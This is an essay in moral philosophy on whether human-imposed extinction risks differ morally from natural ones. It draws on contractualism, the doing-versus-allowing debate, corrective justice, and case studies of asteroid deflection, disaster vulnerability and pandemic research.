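The ex post version of contractualism has an odd implication for risks of extinction. Suppose an activity gives each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. About 8,000 people will die. Because some deaths are practically certain, an ex post contractualist would normally ban the activity unless it prevented comparable harm. Now suppose another activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000, but there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone dies. Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount burdens that are this unlikely, so they might permit the risk of extinction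 and forbid the scattered deaths. They could avoid this result by giving catastrophes special weight, but they would have to justify that weight by something other than the victims' separate burdens.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied contractualism to extinction and considered four reasons why causing it might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and perhaps the only intelligent life, cause people pain or early death, and cause them distress. On this account, the pain, early deaths and distress can make causing extinction wrong because they give living people grounds to reject a principle that allows it. People who never come to exist have no standpoint from which to object, and the loss of civilisation matters only through its effects on people who do exist.

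For contractualists, human extinction would therefore wrong no one if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. A company that killed everyone would wrong everyone alive, but the wrong would be no greater because billions of future people would never live. This view closely fits the complaint against imposed risks, which is a complaint particular people have about how others treat them. But it also prevents contractualists from using the size of the human future to argue that risking extinction is especially wrong.

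In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute an assumption made by Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, that not existing can't harm merely possible people and so such people have no claim to be brought into existence. Drawing on Derek Parfit's work, they argue that nothing in Finneron-Burns's and Frick's moral theories rules out such a claim. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, causing extinction wrongs far more people than are alive when it happens. A serious difficulty is that if possible people have a claim to exist, a couple who decide against having a child may owe somebody a justification, though it is hard to say whom.

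Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of what happens while people are going extinct, so a voluntary end without suffering would not be bad, but a violent one would be about as bad as a catastrophe can be. Some of the suffering would be unique to extinction, because people in an ordinary disaster can hope that others will survive to rebuild and remember them.

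On an equivalence view, human extinction caused by a reckless company is no worse an outcome than extinction caused by an asteroid that kills everyone in the same way, apart from any extra anguish people feel at being betrayed, although only the company wrongs anyone. Someone who thinks the lost future is also bad can agree that only the company wrongs anyone, but will regard the deaths of everyone alive as only part of what makes either disaster bad.

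## The consequentialist case against a moral difference

A consequentialist can agree that people have someone to resent when a company kills them and no one to resent when an asteroid does, and still deny that this is a reason to stop the company first. The argument has three steps:

1. A death is equally bad whatever caused it, if the victim suffers as much and loses as many years.
2. The strength of anyone's reason to prevent a harm depends only on how much harm they would avert and at what cost.
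3. So equal reductions in natural and imposed extinction risk, at equal cost, are equally worth making.

Here, two reductions in risk are equal if they lower the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. On Ord's estimates, removing 1% of the risk from AI would lower the century's risk of existential catastrophe a thousand times as much as removing all of the risk from asteroids. A consequentialist who trusted those estimates would value the AI reduction a thousand times as highly, without giving any weight to the fact that only the risk from AI is created by people.

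In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He was writing about refugees from East Bengal, who had suffered from poverty, a cyclone and a civil war. Under his principle, a donor has no reason to consider whether a family lost its home to the cyclone, a natural hazard, or to the war.

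In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit thought a nuclear war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, so extinction would be much worse than the deaths alone suggest. This reasoning applies equally to extinction caused by a comet.

Consequentialism alone is not enough to support the first step. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1982 that rights violations could count among the bad features of an outcome. Someone who accepts this can judge acts only by their outcomes and still think a murder worse than an equally painful accident. Utilitarians such as Singer reject this because they think only the well-being or preferences of the individuals affected make an outcome better or worse. The second step is even more controversial, since it rules out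 a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm.

### Maria and Wilfred

Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that defenders of ordinary morality have no good explanation of why doing harm should be harder to justify than allowing it. But Kagan had also found a fault in a popular argument against the distinction, Rachels's story of the two men and the drowning cousin. The story shows at most that the distinction makes no difference in that case. It could still matter in others, just as doubling a number makes no difference only if you then multiply by zero. To reject the distinction entirely, a critic has to show that nothing could give it moral weight.

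In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two cases. Maria is driving to hospital on an empty country road and will die if she doesn't get there soon. In the first case, she sees Wilfred, who is injured and will die without help, but if she stops for him she will die herself. In the second, Wilfred is healthy but stuck in the middle of a narrow bridge, and Maria can reach the hospital only by running him over. Intuitively, Maria may drive on in the first case but must not run Wilfred over in the second, even though she will die if she doesn't.

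If Maria has to give up her life in one case and not in the other, something important must differ between them. Carlsmith asks who the difference is important to. Wilfred loses the same life and the same family either way. Carlsmith thinks Wilfred has no reason to give up anything he values so that a bystander fails to save him from the fatal avalanche instead of causing it. A friend who spent money to make sure that any avalanche that killed Wilfred was allowed and not caused would be doing him no favour, and should give the money to Wilfred's children.

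The distinction doesn't seem to serve Maria's interests either, since she may die because of it. Carlsmith doubts that her permission to save herself in the first case and the ban on killing in the second belong together as two sides of a bargain, and thinks such a bargain looks more like a useful social rule than a basic moral truth. If neither Maria nor Wilfred has reason to care about the distinction, it is hard to see why it should matter morally. By the same reasoning, a resident of the factory town would have no reason to pay to swap the fumes for an equal risk from meteorites.

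Rudski and colleagues asked people about lightning and power lines, and found that people do sometimes care whether a risk is natural or imposed by people. But Carlsmith is asking whether they have good reason to care, which that experiment can't show.

Carlsmith considers it circular to reply that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, even if the wrong makes his death no worse for him. Maria wrongs Wilfred by killing him, and not by letting him die, only if killing is harder to justify, which is what the reply was supposed to explain.

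The charge is fair against an argument that appeals only to being wronged. It is less effective if Wilfred has a reason to care that doesn't depend on already knowing which acts wrong him. Warren Quinn, who defended the distinction against Rachels, argued that people's bodies and lives would not really be their own if others could destroy them whenever the total benefit was large enough. Wilfred could want that authority over his life without first having a theory of killing. Similarly, the factory's neighbours have reason to want to live free of the owners' unchecked power. That power affects them while they are alive, so a comparison between two ways of dying leaves it out.

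Carlsmith could ask why authority over one's body should matter so much more than survival. Lying injured by the road, Wilfred would probably give up much of that authority for a lift to hospital. Quinn's argument gives Wilfred a reason to care about this authority, but it doesn't show that the authority is worth Maria's life.

Some philosophers say that people have a stronger claim against being killed than against being left to die, and that there is no deeper explanation. Carlsmith suspects this is the standard view among non-consequentialists. He finds it alienating because it makes morality look like a set of rules unconnected to what anyone has reason to value. Frances Kamm, a prominent non-consequentialist, also thinks that a principle must do more than match our judgments about cases, and that it should express some plausible value or idea of how people relate to each other.

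The distinction between doing and allowing can also give odd results. Carlsmith borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which your financial adviser mistakenly thinks you want to donate money that would save someone's life, and you phone in time to stop the payment. If stopping it counts as killing, you would have been better off morally with a less efficient adviser. A ban on killing one person even to prevent five other killings is also puzzling, because each of the five has the same interest in not being killed as the one.

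Carlsmith doubts that the distinction matters in itself, but he doesn't conclude that consequentialism is true. He expects that a theory with basic duties will fit many of our lasting intuitions best, and considers this a substantial argument for it. He also thinks that ordinary rules against harming people have ample practical support, because they help people trust one another and divide up responsibilities.

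### Victims of injustice and victims of bad luck

A government choosing between a telescope programme and a laboratory inspectorate is usually in a different position from both Maria and the factory owners. Whichever danger it leaves alone, it allows harm that it didn't cause. To favour victims of imposed risks, it needs a reason that applies to third parties.

Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, examine four possible reasons to put victims of unjust harm before victims of bad luck:

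- Victims of unjust harm suffer more.
- Helping them first would help prevent unjust harm in future.
- It is good for the perpetrators if their victims come first.
- It is impersonally better if they come first, meaning better in a way that doesn't depend on its being better for anyone in particular.

Duus-Otterström and Page reject the first three and defend the fourth, because helping these victims secures the value of corrective justice, the righting of wrongs. A utilitarian could accept any of the first three if the facts supported it, since suffering, future harm and benefits to perpetrators are all effects on people's well-being. Only the fourth conflicts with the equal-badness argument.

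The claim is also modest. Duus-Otterström and Page say that the reason can apply differently to different people, depending on their relation to the wrongdoing, and that other considerations can outweigh it, such as how much harm one could relieve. A hospital might treat an assault victim before someone with the same injuries from a fall, but the assault wouldn't justify making a more seriously injured patient wait.

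Corrective justice also seems a poor fit for extinction. It normally means treating or compensating victims after a wrong, which extinction would make impossible. It could support giving priority to preventing an imposed extinction only if preventing a wrong were valuable in itself, apart from preventing the harm.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen considered that claim in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (2016). An optimific wrong is a wrong act that has the best available outcome, such as a surgeon killing one patient to give organs to five others. If a passer-by stops the surgeon, one person will live and five will die of their illnesses. Most people want the passer-by to step in. But if the only reason to do so is the harm to the one patient, the five deaths seem to outweigh it. Someone could avoid this conclusion by holding that every wrong act gives other people an extra reason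 to prevent it. Mogensen argues that it would be a mistake to value preventing wrongs in this way.

The extra reason to prevent a wrong would justify stopping the surgeon only if it were worth more than four lives. Anyone who gave it that weight in general would also have to stop one ordinary murder instead of rescuing five people from a flood, which few would think right. A small extra reason is more plausible, but it wouldn't justify stopping the surgeon.

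People seem to have special duties to repair harm they caused. Douglas (2010), in *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification over Aid?*, asks whether the same is true of a society's institutions. He imagines two members of a minority who suffer from the same headaches. Official discrimination forced one to live on contaminated land, where a toxin caused the condition. The other inherited it through a genetic mutation. The government then prioritizes people whom institutions have harmed, so the first patient gets a complete cure and the second loses all treatment.

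The second patient can object that neither of them controlled what caused the headaches. Even so, several philosophers seem committed to giving the first patient priority. Thomas Pogge holds that institutions should give priority to medical conditions they substantially contribute to. He compares this to the stronger reason we have to help the victim of an accident we helped cause. Thomas Nagel thought society has a different kind of responsibility for natural handicaps than for inequalities it causes. Robert Nozick went further and held that justice calls for redistribution only to correct a past injustice.

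Douglas grants, for the sake of argument, that individuals should repair their own wrongs before helping others, but he denies that this supports the same rule for institutions. John Rawls thought that individuals could be free to pursue their own aims because institutions would keep the overall distribution fair. If a driver helps the person they injured before helping a stranger with a natural illness, a health service can look after the stranger, but individuals are much less likely to be able to make up for neglect by the health service.

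Even if Pogge is right, his principle favours only people harmed by the institutions now deciding whom to help, so it doesn't support a general priority for people harmed by others over people harmed by nature. A government that paid for a dangerous laboratory might therefore have a special duty to make it safe, while a foreign government with no part in the project could treat it like any other hazard.

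### The fallacy of naturalness

A simpler mistake is to think a risk is acceptable because it is natural. Mill, a utilitarian, wrote in *On Nature* (1874) that almost everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another is among "nature's every-day performances". He thought that the feelings people attach to the word "nature" had led them into bad morals and bad law. Arsenic that seeps into a well from the rock is as poisonous as arsenic from a factory, and the family that drinks it needs clean water just as badly.

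*Fallacies of Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists ten common errors, including the fallacy of naturalness, which is to treat a risk's being natural as a reason to accept it. A parent who rejects a vaccine because the disease is natural commits this fallacy. If the parent instead rejects it because the side effects are more dangerous than the disease, they may have the facts wrong, but they are right to compare the dangers.

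The physicist Alvin Weinberg and others proposed a more careful use of nature as a standard. They would use natural levels of risk to help determine which artificial risks are small enough to ignore. *Against the De Minimis Principle* reviews objections to this idea, several of them from the philosopher Martin Peterson. Radon is natural, but its risk is not small enough to ignore. Some artificial risks have no natural level to compare them with. The article adds that facts about nature can't by themselves establish what people ought to accept.

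Hansson, in a passage excerpted by the climate scientist Judith Curry (2013), describes a related error that he calls the sheer size fallacy. This is the argument that people must accept a technology because its risk is smaller than one they already accept, such as that of a falling meteorite. But nobody can choose between the technology and the meteorite. Someone deciding about a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of managing without one. Consequentialists have the same reason to reject the argument, since the factory's fumes cause one expected death whether or not meteorites cause another.

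These fallacies don't show that natural and imposed risks are morally equal, and Hansson doesn't think they are. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), a talk at a Swedish government conference, he complained that experts treat risks as isolated objects, when the public often objects to the act of risking. He also rejected what he called the technocratic dream of calculating the risks in every part of society and then spending money wherever it will reduce the total most. Traffic safety, for example, is part of town planning, and breast cancer screening is part of preventive medicine.

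That is a good objection to counting only deaths, but consequentialists can also count the effects on towns and health services. The deeper disagreement is about adding up benefits and harms across different people. Hansson denies that a polluting industry's advantages to Sweden as a whole can justify health risks that fall entirely on its neighbours.

Suppose the owner of the factory without a filter has $100,000 to spend. A filter would prevent one expected death, while a donation to a medical charity would prevent ten. If the owner can't afford both, and nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist who counts all deaths equally has to recommend the donation. Many people will see this as a reason to reject consequentialism, because the residents would go on breathing the fumes and the owner would seem to be sacrificing their safety to help strangers. Nick Bostrom's comparison of AI development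 to risky surgery raises the similar question of whether to accept an imposed risk in order to reduce deaths from other causes.

A consequentialist can still support a law that requires the filter. If owners could excuse pollution by giving to charity, they would be tempted to exaggerate how much good their donations did, and courts would find their estimates hard to check. Rule-consequentialists build such reasoning into their theory by holding that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. One of those rules could well forbid companies to endanger people without permission. On this view, the rule matters because of its results, so a consequentialist should be willing to change it if another rule would protect people better.

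### When imposed risks deserve more money

Even without a basic moral difference, consequentialists often have practical reasons to deal with imposed risks first. One is that stopping a risky activity can take little money or effort. For example, a company can cancel a dangerous experiment, whereas no one can prevent a volcanic eruption. This reason is weaker if the experiment would have brought large benefits, since cancelling it means losing them.

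Penalties can also change what people do, but they have no effect on an asteroid. *On extinction risk, commons risk, and "natural" disasters* discusses "commons risks", which come from activities that people continue despite knowing they are dangerous. Part of the harm falls on others, so those who profit have too little reason to stop. Economists call such harm to others an externality. If the factory saves $100,000 a year by running without a filter, a yearly charge of more than $100,000 would make the filter the cheaper choice. With a statistical life valued at $7 million, the one expected death would justify a charge many times larger.

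Unlike an asteroid strike, a government's decision to let a company endanger the public for profit can also set a precedent that makes similar risks more likely. The company's competitors may expect the same treatment, so the decision can affect far more than one factory.

Imposed risks can also grow quickly as technologies become more powerful. *Anthropogenic existential risk* points out that these risks are more recent than the risk from asteroids, so humanity's long survival gives less reassurance about them.

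Some practical differences count against spending on imposed risks. A volcano has no operator who can obstruct efforts to reduce the risk, but a company can hide what it is doing, lobby against inspections or move to another country. If it closes, a rival may take over its customers and continue the same work.

To see how much these differences can matter, suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on reducing the risk of extinction over the next century (the costs in this example are invented). In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) estimated the extinction risk from large asteroids at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. The higher figure is about 1 in a million per century. With a constant population of eight billion, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and a programme that halves the risk prevents 4,000 of them.

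Now suppose a laboratory creates the same risk of extinction, and a programme of inspections would halve it. The first two rows of the table compare the programmes when only the source of the risk differs. Each later row changes one thing about the inspection programme in the second row.

| Programme | Cost | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | $1 billion | 4,000 | $250,000 |
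| Laboratory inspections | $1 billion | 4,000 | $250,000 |
| Inspections are cheaper | $200 million | 4,000 | $50,000 |
| Fear of penalties leads a second, equally dangerous laboratory to halve its risk | $1 billion | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| Without inspections, four more equally dangerous laboratories would open | $1 billion | 36,000 | About $28,000 |
| The laboratory's risk would otherwise double every decade | $1 billion | About 409,000 | About $2,400 |
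| Dangerous work moves abroad, cancelling nine-tenths of the benefit | $1 billion | 400 | $2.5 million |

Growth has by far the largest effect. The laboratory's risk is 1 in 10 million in the first decade. If it doubles in each of the next nine, the total over the century is roughly 1 in 10,000. Halving this growing risk prevents about a hundred times as many expected deaths as halving the constant one.

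The ranking would be the same if the government also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction. As long as all the programmes protected the same future, this would multiply the value of every row by the same factor.

Giving imposed risks extra moral weight could still decide some cases. If the government gave a death from the laboratory 10% more weight than a death from an asteroid, this would break the tie in the first two rows in favor of inspections. But if the dangerous work moved abroad, inspections would be the better choice only if a laboratory death had more than ten times the weight of an asteroid death. The surveys of dread and involuntariness suggested at most two or three times the weight.

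The table also leaves out disasters short of extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* points out that humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about the risk of modern civilisation collapsing than about the risk of extinction, and argues that collapse may deserve similar concern. An asteroid programme would probably stop some smaller impacts too. If those impacts would otherwise have killed 1,000 people over the century, the programme would avert 5,000 expected deaths instead of 4,000, and the government should choose it over the inspections in the second row.

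## When a natural hazard can be prevented or redirected

An asteroid programme reduces expected deaths, but it also gives a government a new choice. If an asteroid about 60 metres across were going to hit a city in 2050, it would be a natural hazard. But what people owe the city's residents would change when astronomers found the asteroid, when engineers became able to move it, and again if they tried.

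### Before anyone has seen it

Nobody can warn the residents about the asteroid until someone has detected it. In February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres across exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) reports that over 1,000 people went to hospital, most of them cut by glass after rushing to their windows to look at the flash.

But ignorance can be partly a choice. When Byers and Boley wrote, astronomers had found well over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, but only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre, and even fewer of the smaller ones. How many they find depends on what governments spend on telescopes. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, cited an estimate that $300 million would pay to find over 95% of the largest ones within 30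 years. They estimated that a global impact catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years and would kill some 1.5 billion people, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. A government that refused to help pay for so cheap a search would bear some responsibility if an undetected asteroid then hit.

Allinson (2016), in *The ethical relevance of risk assessment and risk heeding*, distinguishes general, unknown risks from specific risks that decision-makers know or should know about. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a review committee wrote that people who fly in space must accept the risks. Allinson objects that the crew had accepted the general danger of space travel, but nobody had told them about the faulty seals that an engineer had warned of. Similarly, everyone lives with a general danger from asteroids, but once astronomers have calculated that one will hit a particular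 city, officials can't excuse inaction by saying that life is risky.

### Found too late

In a 2021 exercise for planetary-defence specialists, astronomers discovered a fictional asteroid six months before it was due to hit. No spacecraft could reach it in time, so the participants could only protect people by preparing them on the ground. They gradually narrowed the predicted impact area from a strip between Scandinavia and North Africa to the borders of Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic.

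The main duties at this stage are to warn people and help them get away. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which 18 space agencies plan for asteroid threats, asked a group of experts about the law. According to the summary that SMPAG (2021) gave to the United Nations, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to share what they know about a threat. "Elementary considerations of humanity" can also require states to share this information. The phrase comes from a 1949 judgment that held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about a minefield in its waters. A state that gives a careful warning in good faith owes nothing under international law if the asteroid then misses. Human-rights courts have found further duties to protect people from foreseeable disasters.

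If a government has warned everyone and evacuated as many people as it can, nobody has wronged those who still die, unless the lack of time could have been avoided. One lesson of the 2021 exercise was that sensitive surveys of the whole sky a decade earlier could have found the asteroid in time to deflect it.

### 2024 YR4 and the duty to act

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is about the size of the imagined one. A telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) alerts governments and space agencies. The estimate peaked at 3.1% in February 2025. IAWN's *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4* described a corridor of possible impact points running from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The Express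 Tribune's *NASA asteroid 2024 YR4 impact risk rises to 3.1%, potential threat* (2025) reported that over 110 million people were at risk in cities including Lagos and Mumbai, although an asteroid of this size could have struck only one of them.

The European Space Agency (ESA) explained that the figure rose because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid would be in 2032, and Earth filled a growing share of the remaining region. The asteroid itself wasn't getting more dangerous. Roughly speaking, if Earth covers one part in 100 of the region where the asteroid might pass, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shrink that region by two-thirds and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. If Earth falls outside it, the chance drops to almost nothing. By 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave a probability of 0.004%.

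Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until the James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that it will pass the Moon at a distance of more than 20,000 km. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its diameter as about 61 metres and rules out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

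Nobody launched a mission against 2024 YR4. Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* records that SMPAG thought it too early to plan a specific one, and within weeks the danger had gone. But waiting has a cost, because a late push has to be stronger. Byers and Boley give a rule for the change in speed, Δv, that will shift an asteroid's path by one Earth radius when someone pushes it *T* years before it arrives:

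Δv ≈ 3.5 cm per second ÷ *T*

Changing an asteroid's speed by half a centimetre per second is enough to make it miss Earth if the change comes seven years before the expected impact. NASA tested one way of doing this on 26 September 2022, in the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). A spacecraft of about 500 kg crashed into Dimorphos, a 170-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Using assumed values, Byers and Boley estimated that the collision would change the asteroid's speed by roughly a millimetre per second. A change that small would take about 30 years to move Dimorphos aside by one Earth radius. An asteroid 60 metres across has about a twentieth of the mass, so the same collision might move it far enough in less than two years, provided it didn't break the asteroid up.

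If a government has a spacecraft ready that could stop the imagined asteroid but lets it fall, the government allows the deaths, though it still hasn't imposed the risk. Whether it has violated a duty may depend on whose city the asteroid hits. SMPAG's experts concluded that a state must try to protect its own people, as far as its resources allow, but has no legal obligation to help other states in any particular way or to any particular degree.

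Byers and Boley think this is wrong. Germany punishes people who fail to help in an emergency when they could do so without much danger to themselves, and Quebec and Vermont also impose a duty to rescue. Treaties require states to help astronauts and people at sea who are in distress. Byers and Boley infer a general legal duty to help that would cover an approaching asteroid, though it wouldn't oblige a state to build a spacecraft it didn't have. The moral case for helping is strong whatever the law says, if the mission costs little compared with the loss of a city. Suppose a mission costs $1 billion and would certainly save a million people if the asteroid is on course to hit them. At a 3% chance of impact, it prevents 30,000 expected deaths, at about $33,000 each.

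### A deflection that falls short

A push along an asteroid's orbit makes it arrive earlier or later. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so a delay of several minutes can turn a hit into a miss. A shorter delay only moves the point of impact, perhaps into another country. In a 2019 exercise, a fictional asteroid was heading for Denver. The participants sent six spacecraft to deflect it but couldn't agree on sending a nuclear device as a backup. Three of the spacecraft reached the asteroid, and one of the collisions broke it up. Most of it missed Earth, but a 60-metre fragment hit New York.

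Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, report that shifting risk from one region to another was called "extremely problematic" in SMPAG's legal discussions. In a hypothetical example, an asteroid will certainly destroy a city of 1 million people in country Y unless someone deflects it. Engineers can push its path east or west, but the orbit makes the eastward push easier.

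- Pushed east, it has a 75% chance of missing the Earth, a 5% chance of still hitting the city in Y, and a 20% chance of hitting a city of 500,000 in country X.
- Pushed west, it has a 70% chance of missing and a 30% chance of still hitting the city in Y.

If an impact kills everyone in the city it hits, the expected deaths are as follows.

| Choice | Country Y | Country X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
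| Do nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Push east | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Push west | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |

A consequentialist who counts every death equally will push the asteroid east. But that gives each person in X's city, who was in no danger before, a one-in-five chance of death. If nobody has asked them, the risk is fully an imposed one, even though the asteroid is natural and the engineers mean well. Kendal and colleagues describe a view on which leaving the asteroid alone is a mere omission, while whoever redirects it is directly to blame for where it lands. That seems too lenient on those who do nothing, since pushing the asteroid west would save an expected 700,000 lives without endangering anyone new.

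The choice between east and west is harder. People in Y can complain that pushing west leaves them with 250,000 more expected deaths to spare X 100,000. People in X can answer that Y may not use their city as a safety margin. X's answer seems stronger, but it would be much weaker if the eastward path ended in a desert where ten people lived and could easily leave. With years of warning, both countries could also evacuate their cities. The loss would then be mostly homes, which a government can pay for.

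It would help to agree on a rule before anyone knows where the next asteroid will fall. Suppose ten countries all had the same chance of being in Y's place, and all had the same chance of being in X's. A rule of always pushing east in such cases would give each country 15,000 expected deaths, against 30,000 for always pushing west. Each would have reason to accept the eastward rule, and X could no longer object that it got nothing in return for the danger. This is close to Hansson's fair exchange of risks. But actual countries aren't equally exposed, and many don't belong to SMPAG.

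Existing law does little to encourage a rescue. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage the craft causes on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. SMPAG's experts thought this would ordinarily cover damage done by an asteroid that a spacecraft had diverted. Kendal and colleagues point out that a state has no obligation to launch but may face enormous claims if it does, so it may prefer not to. Byers and Boley consider whether X could lawfully attack the launch site first, a question that makes sense only because the danger to X would then come from another state.

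Deflecting an asteroid can also move the danger to a later generation, which had no say in the mission. Keyholes are small regions near a planet where gravity bends a passing asteroid onto a path that brings it back. AlphaGalileo's *Look Out for the Keyhole* explains that if a spacecraft pushes an asteroid through a keyhole, it only postpones the impact.

### Sagan and Ostro's warning

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* traces this worry to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, but the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro made the best-known case for it. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. They expected only about one such opportunity a century among the roughly 100 known asteroids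 around a kilometre across. If all 2,000 or so were mapped, a government might find a suitable one and send it into the Earth within a few years.

Sagan and Ostro supported the search for asteroids but wanted to postpone deflection technology until astronomers found a real threat. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that astronomers would discover an asteroid on course for a global catastrophe in the following century. If astronomers did find one, people would probably have decades to build a defence, so building it early would add very little safety. If people who waited could still stop nine out of ten such asteroids, early development would prevent a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 50,000 a century. Developing the technology early makes the world more dangerous if the chance that someone uses it to cause a comparable catastrophe is higher than that. Sagan and Ostro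 thought the chance of misuse probably was higher, because they had seen Hitler and Stalin rule large industrial states.

The weak point is that there is hardly any evidence for the probability of misuse. Kendal and colleagues think practical constraints have mostly discredited the fear of asteroids as weapons in war. A government with nuclear missiles can destroy a city in half an hour and has little use for a weapon that takes years to arrive and other countries could see coming. This reasoning works well for war but is less convincing for a ruler or sect that wants to kill everybody. Ord considers a deliberate impact extremely unlikely, but possibly still a bigger risk than a natural one.

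The argument also applies mainly to large asteroids and powerful nuclear devices. A small spacecraft like DART can't turn a kilometre-wide asteroid into a weapon at short notice, and asteroids of 2024 YR4's size are more common and harder to find in time. It therefore seems reasonable to keep a few small spacecraft ready and to be much more cautious about nuclear devices. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, though SMPAG's experts thought the UN Security Council could authorise one.

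### Misfortune and injustice

In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the political theorist Judith Shklar argued that the usual distinction between misfortunes caused by nature and injustices caused by wrongdoers is too simple. An earthquake is natural, but if builders left out the steel and inspectors ignored it, the survivors have good reason to be angry as well as sad. Shklar used the term "passive injustice" for the failure of officials and citizens to prevent wrongs and suffering that they could have prevented. She also noticed that people who could have helped have a motive to call a disaster bad luck, so she wanted victims' accounts heard first, though she didn't think victims were always right.

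On this view, a harm that would once have been a misfortune can be an injustice once people are able to act. The imagined city would suffer a misfortune if the asteroid struck unseen despite a decent search, but an injustice if a government had known about it for ten years and kept its spacecraft on the ground to save money.

In *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*, a 1976 *Nature* article, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued that disasters were becoming more frequent although nothing suggested that the Earth's geology or climate had changed enough to explain it. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, above all in poor countries. The 2010 earthquakes in Chile and Haiti fit their argument. Chile's, at magnitude 8.8, released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's, at 7.0. Chile's killed roughly 500 people, while most estimates of the deaths in Haiti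 exceed 100,000. Haiti's earthquake was shallower and closer to a capital city, but Chile also had strict building codes and the money to follow them.

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant shows how a decision can make a natural disaster worse. Nobody could have prevented the tsunami. But according to Allinson, simulations in 2008 had suggested a tsunami risk to the plant, and the operator did not report them to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade". In one group of 328 elderly evacuees, 75 died within a year, 2.7 times the usual rate.

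If we hold people responsible for every disaster that poverty and exposure made worse, however, the idea of responsibility may become too broad to be useful. Haiti's poverty has causes going back over two centuries, including the payments France demanded after independence, foreign occupation and bad government at home. Most of the people responsible are dead. If a Haitian minister had spent the health budget on stronger buildings in 2005, critics could have accused the minister of letting children die of diarrhoea. Some danger remains whatever a poor government does, so it can't have a duty to remove all of it at once.

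The objection is right that "someone could have prevented this" doesn't imply "someone had a duty to prevent it and failed". A builder who left out the steel committed an injustice, because they had a duty, knew the danger and could have met the standard. For deaths that come from general poverty, it may be more accurate to say that richer countries and future governments have reason to change the conditions than to say that someone is to blame. O'Keefe and colleagues can accept this, since their claim is mainly about causes.

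Their claim also matters less as the hazard grows. Good housing can protect a family from an earthquake, but not from an asteroid ten kilometres wide. For a hazard that could kill everyone, whether the deaths are an injustice depends mostly on whether anyone could have found and stopped it.

### Neglected preparations for pandemics

When a new virus jumps from a wild animal to people, how many people it kills depends on how soon doctors report it, whether hospitals have masks, and whether factories can make a vaccine. In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that the world wasn't ready for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic. The United States had handed out tens of millions of masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and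 had not fully replaced them.

Before COVID-19, nobody could have named the virus that causes it, but health officials knew that a virus like it would come and that masks would help. A nurse who caught COVID-19 because she had no mask has a complaint against whoever decided not to restock masks, even if the virus came from a bat. The complaint is weaker when the neglected measure was expensive and its value uncertain, as with keeping vaccine factories on standby for decades.

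### Research that adds one risk to reduce another

Preparing for a pandemic can also create danger. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each announced that their teams had made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which natural strains to watch and to help vaccine makers prepare. But an escaped virus could have started the kind of pandemic they wanted to prevent. If it had, the researchers would have caused the deaths, unlike an official who had failed to buy masks.

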